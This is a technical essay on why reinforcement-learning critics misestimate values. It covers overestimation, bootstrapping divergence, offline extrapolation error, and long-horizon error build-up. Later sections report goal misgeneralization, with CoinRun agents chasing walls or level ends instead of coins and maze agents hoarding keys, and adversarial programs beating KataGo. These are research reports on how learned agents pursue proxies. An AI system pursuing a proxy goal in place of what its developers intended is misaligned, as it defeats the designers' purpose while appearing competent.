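Maxmin Q-learning instead scores each action by the lowest estimate from any critic, then picks the action with the highest score. In the same example, the bias is 0.19 with two critics, −0.07 with three and −0.24 with four. The designer can therefore adjust the bias by changing the number of critics, but the right number depends on how noisy the estimates are and how much the actions differ, which the designer rarely knows. Each extra critic also requires more computation. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias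 Problem of Q-learning* (2026) lists a later method, AdaEQ, that adjusts the number of critics during training.

The best amount of bias may not be zero. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an agent with a single setting that moves its estimates between pessimism and optimism (*Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization*). They found that either bias can be useful, depending on the environment. Overestimates can encourage an agent to explore, while underestimates can keep it away from risky actions.

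### Why optimization finds the critic's errors

Every value estimate is the true value plus an error. Any process that searches for high estimates, such as a max operator, an actor or a planner, favours positive errors as well as high true values. The balance between the two depends on how much the errors vary compared with the true values.

Suppose an agent picks the plan its critic rates highest out of 1,000, and the plans' true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the critic's errors follow the same distribution, the chosen plan has an average estimated value of about 4.6 and an average true value of about 2.3, so the search still finds a good plan. If the errors vary three times as much as the true values, the average estimate rises to about 10.2, but the average true value falls to about 1.0. Searching through more plans would widen the gap between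 the estimate and the true value.

An actor trained to follow the critic's gradient can find errors that random sampling would miss. Fujimoto and colleagues warn that it may settle on a narrow peak, where one action has a high estimate and similar actions do not. TD3 therefore adds a little random noise to the action used to compute each target value, which averages the peak with its surroundings. It also updates the actor half as often as the critics, so that the critics can correct some of their errors between actor updates.

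Exploiting a critic's errors resembles exploiting a flawed reward. In both cases, the agent increases a proxy, and strong optimization leads it to situations where the proxy differs from what it is meant to measure. More capable search makes both problems worse.

If an agent goes to a state that its critic overrates, the rewards turn out lower than predicted and the estimate falls. But if the flaw is in the reward function, the agent receives the high reward the critic predicted, so the estimate stays high. An agent should therefore exploit a critic's error only temporarily, provided it keeps learning and visits the states it overrates. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot correct its overestimates this way.

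### Planning agents

A planner can prevent overestimates from being checked even while the agent keeps collecting experience. Lin, Wang and colleagues studied TD-MPC2, an agent that controls simulated robots, in *TD-M(PC)²* (2025). The agent simulates many short sequences of actions with a learned model, scores each by its predicted rewards plus the critic's estimate for the final state, and carries out the first action of the highest-scoring sequence. It also has an actor, and its critic learns the value of following that actor.

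Lin and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with the average return from 100 episodes in which the actor alone was in control:

| Task | Numbers in each action | Value error |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a one-legged robot upright | 4 | 15% |
| Making a dog trot | 36 | 231% |
| Sliding task for a humanoid with hands | 61 | 746% |
| Making a humanoid with hands run | 61 | 2,159% |

The errors on the harder tasks did not shrink towards zero with training. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the planner, which collects the experience, and the actor, whose actions appear in the critic's targets. The actor comes to favour actions that the critic overrates, but the planner often chooses better ones, so the agent rarely experiences the disappointing results of the overrated actions.

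A small world with two exits illustrates how overestimation bias can distort behaviour. A planning agent that starts on the left always reaches the exit worth 10 and never visits the other one, which its critic overrates. If it later starts on the right, the uncorrected error leads it to the wrong exit. An agent that followed its critic without planning would have gone to the overrated exit early and corrected the estimate.

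Planning also partly protects the agent from overestimation, because the critic scores only what lies beyond the end of each plan. This helps explain how TD-MPC2 can perform well on some tasks despite a large bias. Lin and colleagues reduced the bias by training the actor to stay close to the planner's past actions, and performance improved most on the humanoid tasks.

TD-MPC2's critic can also underestimate returns. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares versions of the critic on a running dog controlled by the policy of another agent, BMPC. The version trained without TD-MPC2's planner greatly underestimated the returns and predicted almost the same value for every episode, while the version trained with the planner underestimated them by much less. The underestimation probably occurred because the critic had seen too little of the behaviour that leads to high returns. This result is compatible with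 Lin and colleagues' finding of overestimation, because they tested the critic on the actor trained to raise its estimates, whereas BMPC's behaviour had not been selected to raise that critic's estimates.

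## How bootstrapping errors distort behaviour

When a critic bootstraps, an error in its estimate for one state enters the training targets of the states before it. Suppose the critic in the corridor wrongly estimates V(C) as 2 instead of 1. The target for B becomes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 instead of 0.9, and the target for A then becomes 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 instead of 0.81.

The errors in the corridor soon disappear. The step from C to D brings a real reward of 1, so the next pass corrects V(C), and two more passes correct B and A. This works because the agent keeps visiting C and because a table stores each state's value separately. When a neural network is trained on old data, the agent may not revisit C, and changing the network's estimate for one state may also change its estimates for others.

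### How small errors add up

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, express the build-up as an inequality:

error in Q(s, a) ≤ fitting error + γ × largest expected error in the next state

The fitting error is the distance between a new estimate and its target. If it is 0.01 everywhere and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the errors can build up to 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1. The values could therefore be wrong by a hundred times the error found by checking each estimate against its target.

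This bound holds only while the fitting errors stay small. A network shares its weights between states, so updating one estimate also changes others, sometimes including the one used to compute the target.

### Two states and one weight

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published a minimal example of bootstrapping error in 1997. The critic has a single weight, w, and estimates the value of the first state as w and the value of the second as 2w. The first state leads to the second, where the agent usually stays for several steps before the episode ends. Every reward is 0, so the correct weight is 0.

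With a discount of 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, an update of the first state gives

w ← w + 0.1 × (0.99 × 2w − w) = 1.098w

The update is meant to close the gap between the estimate, w, and its target, 1.98w. It raises the estimate by 0.098w, but it also raises the target by 0.194w, so the gap widens. After 100 updates, w is about 11,500 times its original size. The same thing happens, more slowly, at any discount above 0.5.

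Updates of the second state pull the other way. While the agent stays there, the target is 1.98w and the estimate is 2w, and each update multiplies w by 0.996. On the last step of the episode the target is 0, and the update multiplies w by 0.6. Stability depends on how often the second state gets its turn. For an episode with ten steps in the second state:

| Updates | Effect on w |
|---|---|
| First state only | Grows by 9.8% per update |
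| One of the first state, one of the second (picked at random from the ten) | Grows by about 5% per pair, on average |
| Every step of the episode once | Shrinks by about 36% per episode |

Updating the second state therefore restores stability if the critic trains on it as often as the agent visits it. Updating each state equally often is not enough here.

Suppose we add a choice between two doors to the example. One leads to the first state, and the other ends the episode with a reward of 5. If w starts at 1 and the critic trains only on the first state, the estimate for the first door exceeds 5 after 18 updates. From then on, the agent chooses the first door, which leads to no reward, instead of the reward of 5.

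### The deadly triad

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the combination that causes this failure the deadly triad. It consists of function approximation (one set of weights serves many states), bootstrapping, and off-policy training, in which the data do not match the behaviour the critic is evaluating. Removing any one of them prevents the failure in the example. A table would store the two values separately. A Monte Carlo target would be the actual return, 0, so each update of the first state would multiply w by 0.9. On-policy data would include the second state often enough to prevent the failure.

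The DQN combines all three parts of the deadly triad, yet it learned to play Atari games. To find out how often the triad makes value estimates diverge in practice, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, trained 336 DQN variants on 57 games, three times each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude. They called any estimate beyond that limit soft divergence.

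No run diverged without bound, but soft divergence occurred in 61 percent of the runs that used plain Q-learning. Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. In the two-state example, the values also grew at first and then settled at 0 when the critic had a second adjustable number.

Each part of the triad affected the result:

- **Bootstrapping.** With plain Q-learning, 94 percent of runs diverged softly when the target contained one real reward before the value estimate, and 21 percent when it contained ten.
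- **Off-policy data.** Replaying mainly the transitions with large TD errors, which distorts how often each state appears, raised the rate from 52 to 77 percent.
- **Function approximation.** The researchers expected larger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less. The rate instead rose from 53 percent for small networks to 67 percent for larger ones, although the larger ones played better.

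Double Q-learning, the remedy for overestimation bias, reduced the rate to about 10 percent. Part of the reduction came from computing targets with an earlier copy of the network. In the two-state example, using an earlier copy only delays the divergence.

Agents whose value estimates exceeded any return possible in the game usually played badly. But some had estimates around 1,000 and still played reasonably well, because the critic ranked the actions in roughly the right order. The error in these agents would have been noticeable from the critic's estimates but not from their play.

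There is still no complete account of when a deep network will diverge. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) analyses when an update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two sets of Q-values closer together. The paper uses this analysis to build an algorithm that trained stably without an earlier copy of the network or a second critic. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still treats the triad of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training as a reason to prefer on-policy training.

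### Learning from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning, also called batch reinforcement learning, is the most extreme form of off-policy training because the agent cannot act at all. It learns from a stored dataset, for instance because trial and error with a real robot or car would be slow or dangerous. Its targets still contain the value of an action in the next state, and the network estimates that value even if the action never appears in the dataset. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

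Suppose every pass in a dataset goes right along the corridor. The data contain no steps to the left, and the network happens to assign stepping left a value of 3 in B and 0 elsewhere. Stepping right in B has its correct value of 0.9, but the target for stepping right in A uses the value of the best action in B, which gives 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. An agent that acts on these values steps right from A and left from B, over and over. It never reaches D, even though every pass in its training data did.

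Unlike the offline agent, an agent that could practise would correct its guess. With a step size of 1, its first move left from B would lower the guess from 3 to 2.43, and after six such moves the guess would be about 0.85, below the 0.9 for going right.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with an actor-critic algorithm called DDPG. They trained offline agents on three kinds of data:

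- **Final buffer.** Everything that another DDPG agent experienced in a million steps of training, with a lot of random noise in its actions so that the data would be diverse.
- **Concurrent.** The experience of a second agent that trained at the same time. Both agents learned from the same data with the same algorithm, but only one of them controlled the robot.
- **Imitation.** A million steps by a trained expert.

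The offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data in all three tests, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The concurrent test isolates the cause best. The agent in control tried the actions its own critic overrated, so the data recorded their disappointing results. The passive agent's critic overrated other actions, and the data had no results for those because neither agent tried them. When trained on expert data, the offline agent quickly abandoned the expert's actions for ones its critic wrongly rated higher.

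Fujimoto and colleagues also give an example with two states and two actions, where the only reward is 1 for taking action 1 in state 0. The dataset holds one round of perfect behaviour: action 1 in state 0, then action 0 in state 1. An older algorithm estimates each action's value from the most similar recorded states where that action was taken. Because each action has only one record, the algorithm gives it the same value in both states, about 5.26 for action 1 and 4.74 for action 0 if the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent therefore repeats action 1 even in state 1, where it earns nothing.

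### Staying close to the data

The simplest defence is to restrict the agent to actions that the data support. Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced in the same paper, trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the dataset. A second network adjusts the proposals within a small range, and the agent takes the adjusted action with the highest Q-value. BCQ reduces to imitation with one proposal and no adjustment, and approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of proposals and the range of adjustment grow.

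BCQ matched or beat the agent behind the data in every test. After training on 100,000 steps by an expert that acted at random 30 percent of the time and noisily otherwise, it performed far better than that expert had. On expert data, letting BCQ adjust actions over a wider range lowered performance and made the value estimates less stable, as one would expect if unfamiliar actions were the cause.

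A later comparison, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), found that when a single policy generated all the data, the existing offline algorithms failed to outperform that policy.

One explanation is that BCQ stays too close to its data. If the data come from an agent that acts at random, a policy that resembles them will also act nearly at random, even where the data show which actions work. The BEAR algorithm of Kumar, Tucker and colleagues loosens this constraint. Its policy may choose any action that appears reasonably often in the data, and may choose it much more often than it appears there.

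"Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction" compares BEAR with other algorithms on simulated robots. Each algorithm learned from a million steps of random, mediocre or near-optimal behaviour, with five runs on each dataset. On mediocre data, BEAR clearly beat both BCQ and an ordinary actor-critic. BCQ often did about as well as plain imitation. BEAR was also the only one of these methods that learned well from both random and near-optimal data, though its performance sometimes declined in long runs.

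The ordinary actor-critic often did well on random data and failed on near-optimal data. Random data cover a wide range of actions, so few are unfamiliar to the critic. It cannot learn that mistakes are bad from expert data, which contain none. On expert data for HalfCheetah, a running robot, a standard agent had negative returns and very large positive Q-values, and more expert data did not help.

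### Lowering the values of unsupported actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the critic instead of restricting the policy. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty = c × ( average Q of the actions the policy favours − average Q of the actions in the data )

Minimising it lowers the values of actions that the policy favours and raises the values of actions in the data. These effects largely cancel for an action that is in both groups. If the policy favours an action that is missing from the data, only the lowering applies.

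When a table stores the values, each update lowers an action's target by c (p/d − 1), where p is how often the policy chooses the action and d is how often the action appears in the data. For example, if 90 percent of the actions in the data are right and 10 percent are left, the target for left falls by 9c when the policy always goes left. The target for right falls by only 0.11c when the policy always goes right. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues prove that with a large enough c, the critic's average estimate for the policy does not exceed the policy's true value. They leave a full analysis of deep networks to future work.

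The Hopper results depend heavily on the data. Random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. SAC is a standard actor-critic with no protection against extrapolation error.

| Data | SAC | Imitation | BEAR | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.3 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 10.8 |
| Mediocre | 0.8 | 29.0 | 47.6 | 58.0 |
| Expert | 0.7 | 109.0 | 110.3 | 109.9 |
| Random and expert mixed | 5.6 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 110.5 |

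SAC performed best when trained on the lowest-quality data. When trained on expert data, it did barely better than chance, while plain imitation matched the expert. CQL had a large advantage on mixed data, where telling good actions from bad ones is important.

The researchers also compared the critics' estimates with the returns the policies actually earned. On the mediocre data, taking the smaller of two critics' estimates, which works well for agents that can practise, gave values about 26 trillion too high. Taking the smallest of twenty still gave values 885,000 too high. BEAR's estimate was 4.3 too high and CQL's was 7.5 too low.

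The penalty in conservative Q-learning (CQL) is smallest for a policy that copies the data, however good or bad the behaviour in it. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed random and expert behaviour in different proportions for two simulated robots and found that CQL did worse as the share of random behaviour grew. An agent trained with CQL may keep to a mediocre routine because the dataset contains few examples of a better one.

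This makes it harder to read goals from an offline critic. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues show that CQL in effect maximises the return estimated from the data, minus a penalty for departing from the behaviour in the data. A low value may therefore mean that an action is bad or only that it is rare in the data, even though the reward function does not penalise rare actions.

Without such a penalty, the errors go in the opposite direction and may last as long as the agent does. In these agents, such lasting errors are poorly described as part of what the agent wants, although the critic view would count them that way. The SAC agent's critic rated some unfamiliar movements extremely highly, but the agent did not competently pursue anything as a result and failed at the task, so "error" is a better word than "goal".

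### Values that no available policy can earn

A critic can also go wrong without noise or missing data. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) describes an error called delusional bias, which arises because a network can represent only some policies. Each update assumes, separately for each state, that the agent will take the best action in the next state, but the network may be unable to represent a policy that takes all those actions.

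Suppose an agent passes through two rooms. In the first, going right ends the episode with a reward of 3, and going left leads to the second room. There, going right earns 10 and going left earns nothing. The best plan is to go left, then right, but suppose the network is so simple that it must prefer the same direction in both rooms. An update that uses the best action in the second room, regardless of the choice in the first, will value going left in the first room at 10 (without discounting). No policy available to the agent can earn that. If the agent acts on this estimate, it goes left in both rooms and gets nothing, when it could have earned 3 by going right in the first.

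A larger network might help because it can represent more policies, but more data would not, since every reward in the example is already known exactly. Inconsistent assumptions can also make the values too low, or make the agent cycle between policies without settling on one.

Lu and colleagues' remedy is to attach to each value a record of the choices it relies on, and to combine only values whose records are compatible. They prove that this removes the bias, but their algorithms store values in tables, which is impractical for large problems. *ConQUR* (2020) adapts the idea to larger networks. Checking exact consistency takes a lot of computation, so *ConQUR* instead penalises the network for training targets that conflict with choices assumed earlier.

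### Long tasks

Errors can pile up even when the data cover everything and the network can represent the right answer. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a simulated combination lock, a row of states with two buttons in each. The correct button moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of -1 for every step until it reaches the end.

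They compared two versions of DQN. The standard version bootstraps after every step. The other adds up the rewards for 64 steps before it uses a value estimate:

target = r₁ + r₂ + … + r₆₄ + (best value 64 steps later)

In a lock with 4,096 states, information from the end has to pass through about 4,096 estimates in the first version and 64 in the second. There is no discounting to shrink the errors on the way, so if each estimate added a bias of 0.01, the totals at the start would be about 41 and 0.64.

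In the experiment, the two versions had similar TD errors, but the standard version's Q-values were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the end. Its performance also fell faster as the lock got longer. Larger networks, smaller step sizes and slower target updates helped little or not at all.

The errors are largest near the start, where the correct values of the two buttons are closest together. Pressing the wrong button in the first state wastes only one step, compared with 100 in the hundredth, so the correct values in the first state differ by 1 out of thousands. A small error that affects one button more than the other is enough to make the agent press the wrong one, and it may keep doing so without ever leaving the start.

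Subtracting the value of the next state from each Q-value seems to reveal the goal of such a critic. Because its TD errors are small, this test would recover almost exactly the designer's reward of −1 per step until the end, even though the critic would still direct the agent to the wrong buttons.

Park and colleagues found similar trouble in four hard robotics tasks, such as moving eight cubes into place and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. They generated up to a billion steps of data for each task, a thousand times the usual amount, and excluded goals that would require the agent to handle unfamiliar situations. None of four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely with the cubes. Success rates often stopped improving well below 100 percent, and enlarging the network to 591 million parameters, up to 35 times its original size, was not enough to master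 the tasks either.

Less frequent bootstrapping helped on many of the tasks, even with the same network and otherwise the same training. But long tasks are hard for the policy as well as the critic, because the right action can depend in complicated ways on a distant goal. In the cube task, agents made no progress until the researchers split the policy in two, with one part choosing a nearby subgoal and the other working towards it. Their method, SHARSA, combines this split with less frequent bootstrapping, and was the only approach to make real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master them all.

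Looking further ahead before bootstrapping introduces its own error. The sum of the next 64 rewards depends on what the agent in the dataset did during those steps. If it made a good move and then blundered, the blunder lowers the target value for the good move. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes nearly optimal behaviour within each short stretch of data. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows three ways in which shortening the horizon can make the best policy impossible to identify, but leaves open which tasks and datasets avoid the problem.

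## Whether a critic can come to value the wrong things

If a critic overrates a roulette bet, more bets will eventually correct the error. Other errors could persist through any amount of ordinary training. If some feature of the environment always accompanies reward, a critic can predict every reward correctly by attaching value to that feature, which researchers call a proxy, instead of to whatever earns the reward. The critic's estimates are then wrong only where the proxy or the reward occurs without the other.

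### A proxy leaves no error to correct

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for touching a coin, which ends the episode, and the coin always lies against a wall. A simple critic estimates the value of the moment just before the touch by adding up what is in view:

V = w₁ × coin + w₂ × wall

The coin input is 1 when the coin is in view. The wall fills more of the screen, so its input is 3. Both weights start at 0, and each update changes them in proportion to their inputs. The TD error reaches zero when the coin's weight, w₁, is 0.1 and the wall's weight, w₂, is 0.3, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.

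| In view | True value | Estimate halfway through training | Estimate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wall, with no coin in the level | 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Coin, away from any wall | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

During training, the agent encounters only the situation in the top row, where the estimate improves from 0.5 to 1. The same updates make the estimate for a bare wall worse.

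This suggests a way to distinguish a mistaken estimate from a misplaced goal. A mistaken estimate differs, on average, from the rewards and next-state values used in training, so more training of the same kind reduces the error. A critic has a misplaced goal if its estimates fit all its training data but, outside that data, consistently follow something other than the reward. Requiring consistency excludes extrapolation error, which also can't be detected from a fixed dataset but need not follow any particular feature.

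One objection is that new data would correct the proxy too. A single level with a bare wall would produce a TD error of −0.9, so the critic might have a false belief that walls bring reward, not a goal of reaching them. For a plain critic this objection is largely right. Its output is a single number that does not separate what it predicts from what it favours, so we cannot tell from the critic alone whether "belief" or "goal" is the better word. The criterion is therefore relative to a body of training data. We can use it to predict which errors further training will remove, which matters because developers often stop training before they deploy an agent.

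The coin example also differs from the predicted failure of honesty in the imagined chatbot, where users' mistakes made the reward itself favour the proxy. The reward in the coin example is correct, but the data don't distinguish the proxy from the intended goal.

### What the CoinRun critic learned

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment in CoinRun, a platform game that generates a new level for each episode. The agent starts at the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for everything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

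The researchers then put the coin in random places. The PPO-trained agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as well as before. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in unfamiliar situations but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded.

Across 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. A separate calculation of which parts of the screen most affected the estimate highlighted the wall at the end of the level at least as strongly as the coin.

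The critic's estimates at the end wall are better evidence than its estimates in the middle of a level. A critic estimates the return of its own agent's policy, and this policy usually ran past coins in the middle, so a coin there raised the expected return less than it would have for an agent that sought coins. At the end wall, there is no reward to collect without a coin, yet the estimate stayed about as high as with one. Training could not have penalised the critic for this, because every end wall in training had a coin beside it.

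### The wall that the policy ran through

In a further test, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. If the policy had shared the critic's proxy, the agent should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin would have been in training, and fell once the agent was past the wall.

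The researchers conclude that the policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned to seek the coin. In training, moving right always ended at the wall where the coin was, so the data fitted all three goals and the policy and critic could learn different ones.

The test is stronger evidence about the policy than about the critic. Scenes beyond the wall never occurred in training, so the critic's low estimates there could be arbitrary. The high estimates in front of a wall with no coin don't have this problem, because both tests show them.

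As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the critic test, so the finding rests on one game and one training method. Later experiments on goal misgeneralization mostly examine policies. Naderi and colleagues found that their Crafter critic relied heavily on the agent's inventory, but they did not train it with a proxy and then separate the proxy from the reward.

### Keys, chests and corners

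A proxy can also be a means to the reward. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent moves through a maze, collects keys and uses one key to open each chest. Only opening chests earns a reward. Training levels have twice as many chests as keys, and test levels have twice as many keys as chests.

Each key opens one chest, so the number of chests the agent can open is at most the smaller of the two counts. If a level has 3 keys and 6 chests, every key lets the agent open another chest, and a critic that valued keys as highly as chests would predict the rewards well. With 6 keys and 3 chests, three of the keys are useless, but in the test levels the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory, in the corner of the screen.

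This behavior resembles that of agents that treat means as ends, except that the designers' reward function never rewarded keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were an attractive proxy because the agent comes across them more often than it opens chests. This result describes the policy's behavior, and the critic may have learned something else, as it did in CoinRun.

It is hard to predict which proxy an agent will follow. One agent that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. But Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their own mazes.

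Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal way to tell a wrong goal from incompetence. It compares how well an agent's path is explained by heading for a target and by following a rule without one. On a small grid, when an agent headed for the goal's old location, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it had a target. For an agent that had memorised a route and then got lost, the probability was about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

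### How much new data it takes

A small amount of new data can help correct a proxy. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it, and more such levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 percent of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

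Other tasks needed more training levels that separate the intended goal from its proxy. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" was a proxy. They varied the share of levels in which the two goals differed, from 0.001 to 10 percent. The proxy survived until the share reached about 10 percent, both in this maze and in their version of keys and chests. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 percent was enough.

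A theorem gives a simple reason why rare evidence against a proxy goal may fail to steer training away from it. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels separates the proxy from the true goal. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere then falls short of the best possible average return by at most α. If α is 0.01, training that stops within 0.01 of the best return may therefore stop at a policy that pursues the proxy. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is.

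One remedy is to train the agent on more of the levels that separate the intended goal from the wrong one. A program can find these levels by selecting for high regret, which is the best return possible in a level minus the return the policy earns there. For example, an agent that runs to the corner while the cheese lies elsewhere has high regret. In the cheese maze, every version of this method produced agents that sought the cheese when only 1 percent of the original levels separated the goals. In keys and chests, one version did worse than random sampling because it estimated the best possible return from the agent's own past successes, which were rare in levels with few chests. The method assumes that developers can generate levels that separate the goals and that the reward is correct in them.

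*CoinRun* (2023) describes a method for use when no more rewards are available. The program forms two hypotheses about what earned the reward in training, such as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level, and a person chooses between them. The person's choice provides information that the training data do not contain.

Agents can also keep an old goal after training on new data. Brown and Young trained PPO agents to reach an object of a certain shape and colour, then trained copies to reach a different object. The copies kept preferences from the first stage, even for features that the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, the copies came to favour it more strongly, and their preference for the new feature grew less.

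Their model of this works much like the critic with the coin and the wall. In a simplified version where all features are equally easy to learn, training on a red cross until its score reaches 1 gives "red" and "cross" 0.5 each. A red diamond then starts at 0.5, and training adds the missing 0.5 in equal parts to "red" and "diamond":

| Feature | After training on the red cross | After training on the red diamond |
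|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Cross | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0.25 |

A red cross now scores 1.25 and a red diamond 1, so the model ranks the old goal above the new one. The second stage contains no crosses, so nothing in it lowers their score. To lower it, the developers would have to include crosses that earn no reward.

The preferences were also fairly orderly. Brown and Young let each agent choose between pairs of objects, most of which it had never seen together. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the held-out pairs. This supports describing such errors as goals rather than noise, at least for policies in small mazes. The researchers trained each agent only once and did not examine the critics.

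### KataGo's confidence in lost positions

Critics can also be badly wrong in programs that play far better than any human. KataGo is a Go program modeled on AlphaZero, and its critic also learns to predict the results of games the program plays against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it lost to human amateurs.

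The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. Wang and colleagues examined KataGo's value estimates move by move. In a typical loss, its estimated chance of winning was over 99 percent for most of the game and then collapsed, often only one move before the capture. Its predictions were unusually poor compared with those in ordinary games until about 40 to 50 moves from the end.

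Searching further ahead helped KataGo, but it still lost 72 percent of games with 10 million search steps per move. That much search can take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions of this kind. The original adversary soon lost all 50 games against a version that searched very little. But after more training, the adversary used a slight variation of the same trick to win 47 percent of games against the improved network at 4,096 search steps.

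Later defences did no better. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three:

- **More practice from ring positions.** A new adversary won 56 percent of games against KataGo's network of May 2024, even at 65,536 search steps. Another beat the network of December 2023 in 91 percent of games at 512 steps, with an unrelated trick in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.
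- **Repeated attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the defended program beat all but the latest of the adversaries from those rounds. A fresh adversary then won 81 percent of games at 512 steps, with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power for training.
- **A different kind of network.** The researchers trained a professional-level program on a vision transformer, in case the usual convolutional network was at fault. Ring attacks beat that too.

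These are win rates, so they do not directly measure how confident the defended networks were in lost positions, but they weaken the objection that new data would correct such errors. Training on the new games corrected the networks' errors in the positions those games contained, but did not teach them a general rule about rings that beginners learn easily. Tseng and colleagues suspect that a program that plays only against itself gets too narrow a range of experience.

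By the criterion above, KataGo has a lasting blind spot but not a misplaced goal. Its estimates fit the games it normally plays and fail outside them, but it does not competently pursue some other aim. A very similar failure occurs with rare patterns that nobody designed as an attack. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) tested a network on a problem in which Black can save a group by first letting White capture some stones. In one position, the network gave White a value of 0.99, close to a certain win. The study suggested that such patterns may be too uncommon in the training data.

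### What TD training does to generalization

KataGo's critic learns from final results, so bootstrapping cannot have caused its blind spot. Bootstrapping may still make it harder for other critics to generalize. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) showed that TD learning corrects some patterns of error much faster than others.

Suppose every estimate is too high by 1 and γ is 0.99. The targets are then too high by 0.99, so the TD error is only −0.01 and learning is slow. If the estimates are instead too high by 1 in one state and too low by 1 in the next, the TD error in the first state is −1.99. In general, for estimates stored in a table,

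remaining error = initial error × exp( −t (1 − γλ) )

where t is the amount of training and λ describes how the error changes from one state to the next. It is 1 for an error that is the same everywhere and −1 for one that changes sign at every step. By t = 1, TD learning has removed about 1 percent of the uniform error and 86 percent of the alternating one. Monte Carlo learning removes 63 percent of both.

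A neural network generalizes well when similar states have similar values, but TD learning produces the smooth part of the value function late in training. Early on, the network has to fit targets that differ sharply between similar states, which encourages it to treat each state separately. Lyle and colleagues measured this effect by updating a network on one state and recording how its estimates for other states changed. In Atari games with frequent rewards, the networks' updates came to resemble those of a lookup table, where updating one state leaves the others unchanged. In Procgen, a collection of games that includes CoinRun, critics that shared no weights with the policy generalized less between states than policies did, at least early in training.

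This might help explain why CoinRun's critic and policy learned different things. It does not explain the critic's proxy, since a lookup table would not be expected to give a high value to a wall without a coin. The critic overgeneralized its estimate to a new situation, whereas weak generalization would more likely produce scattered errors.

Newer work has not settled the question. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) found that training small critics on larger batches lowered their TD error on the training data but raised it on data held back for testing. In its experiments, the main cause was the targets, which small networks compute poorly for unfamiliar data. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) also found that larger batches often make TD learning worse.

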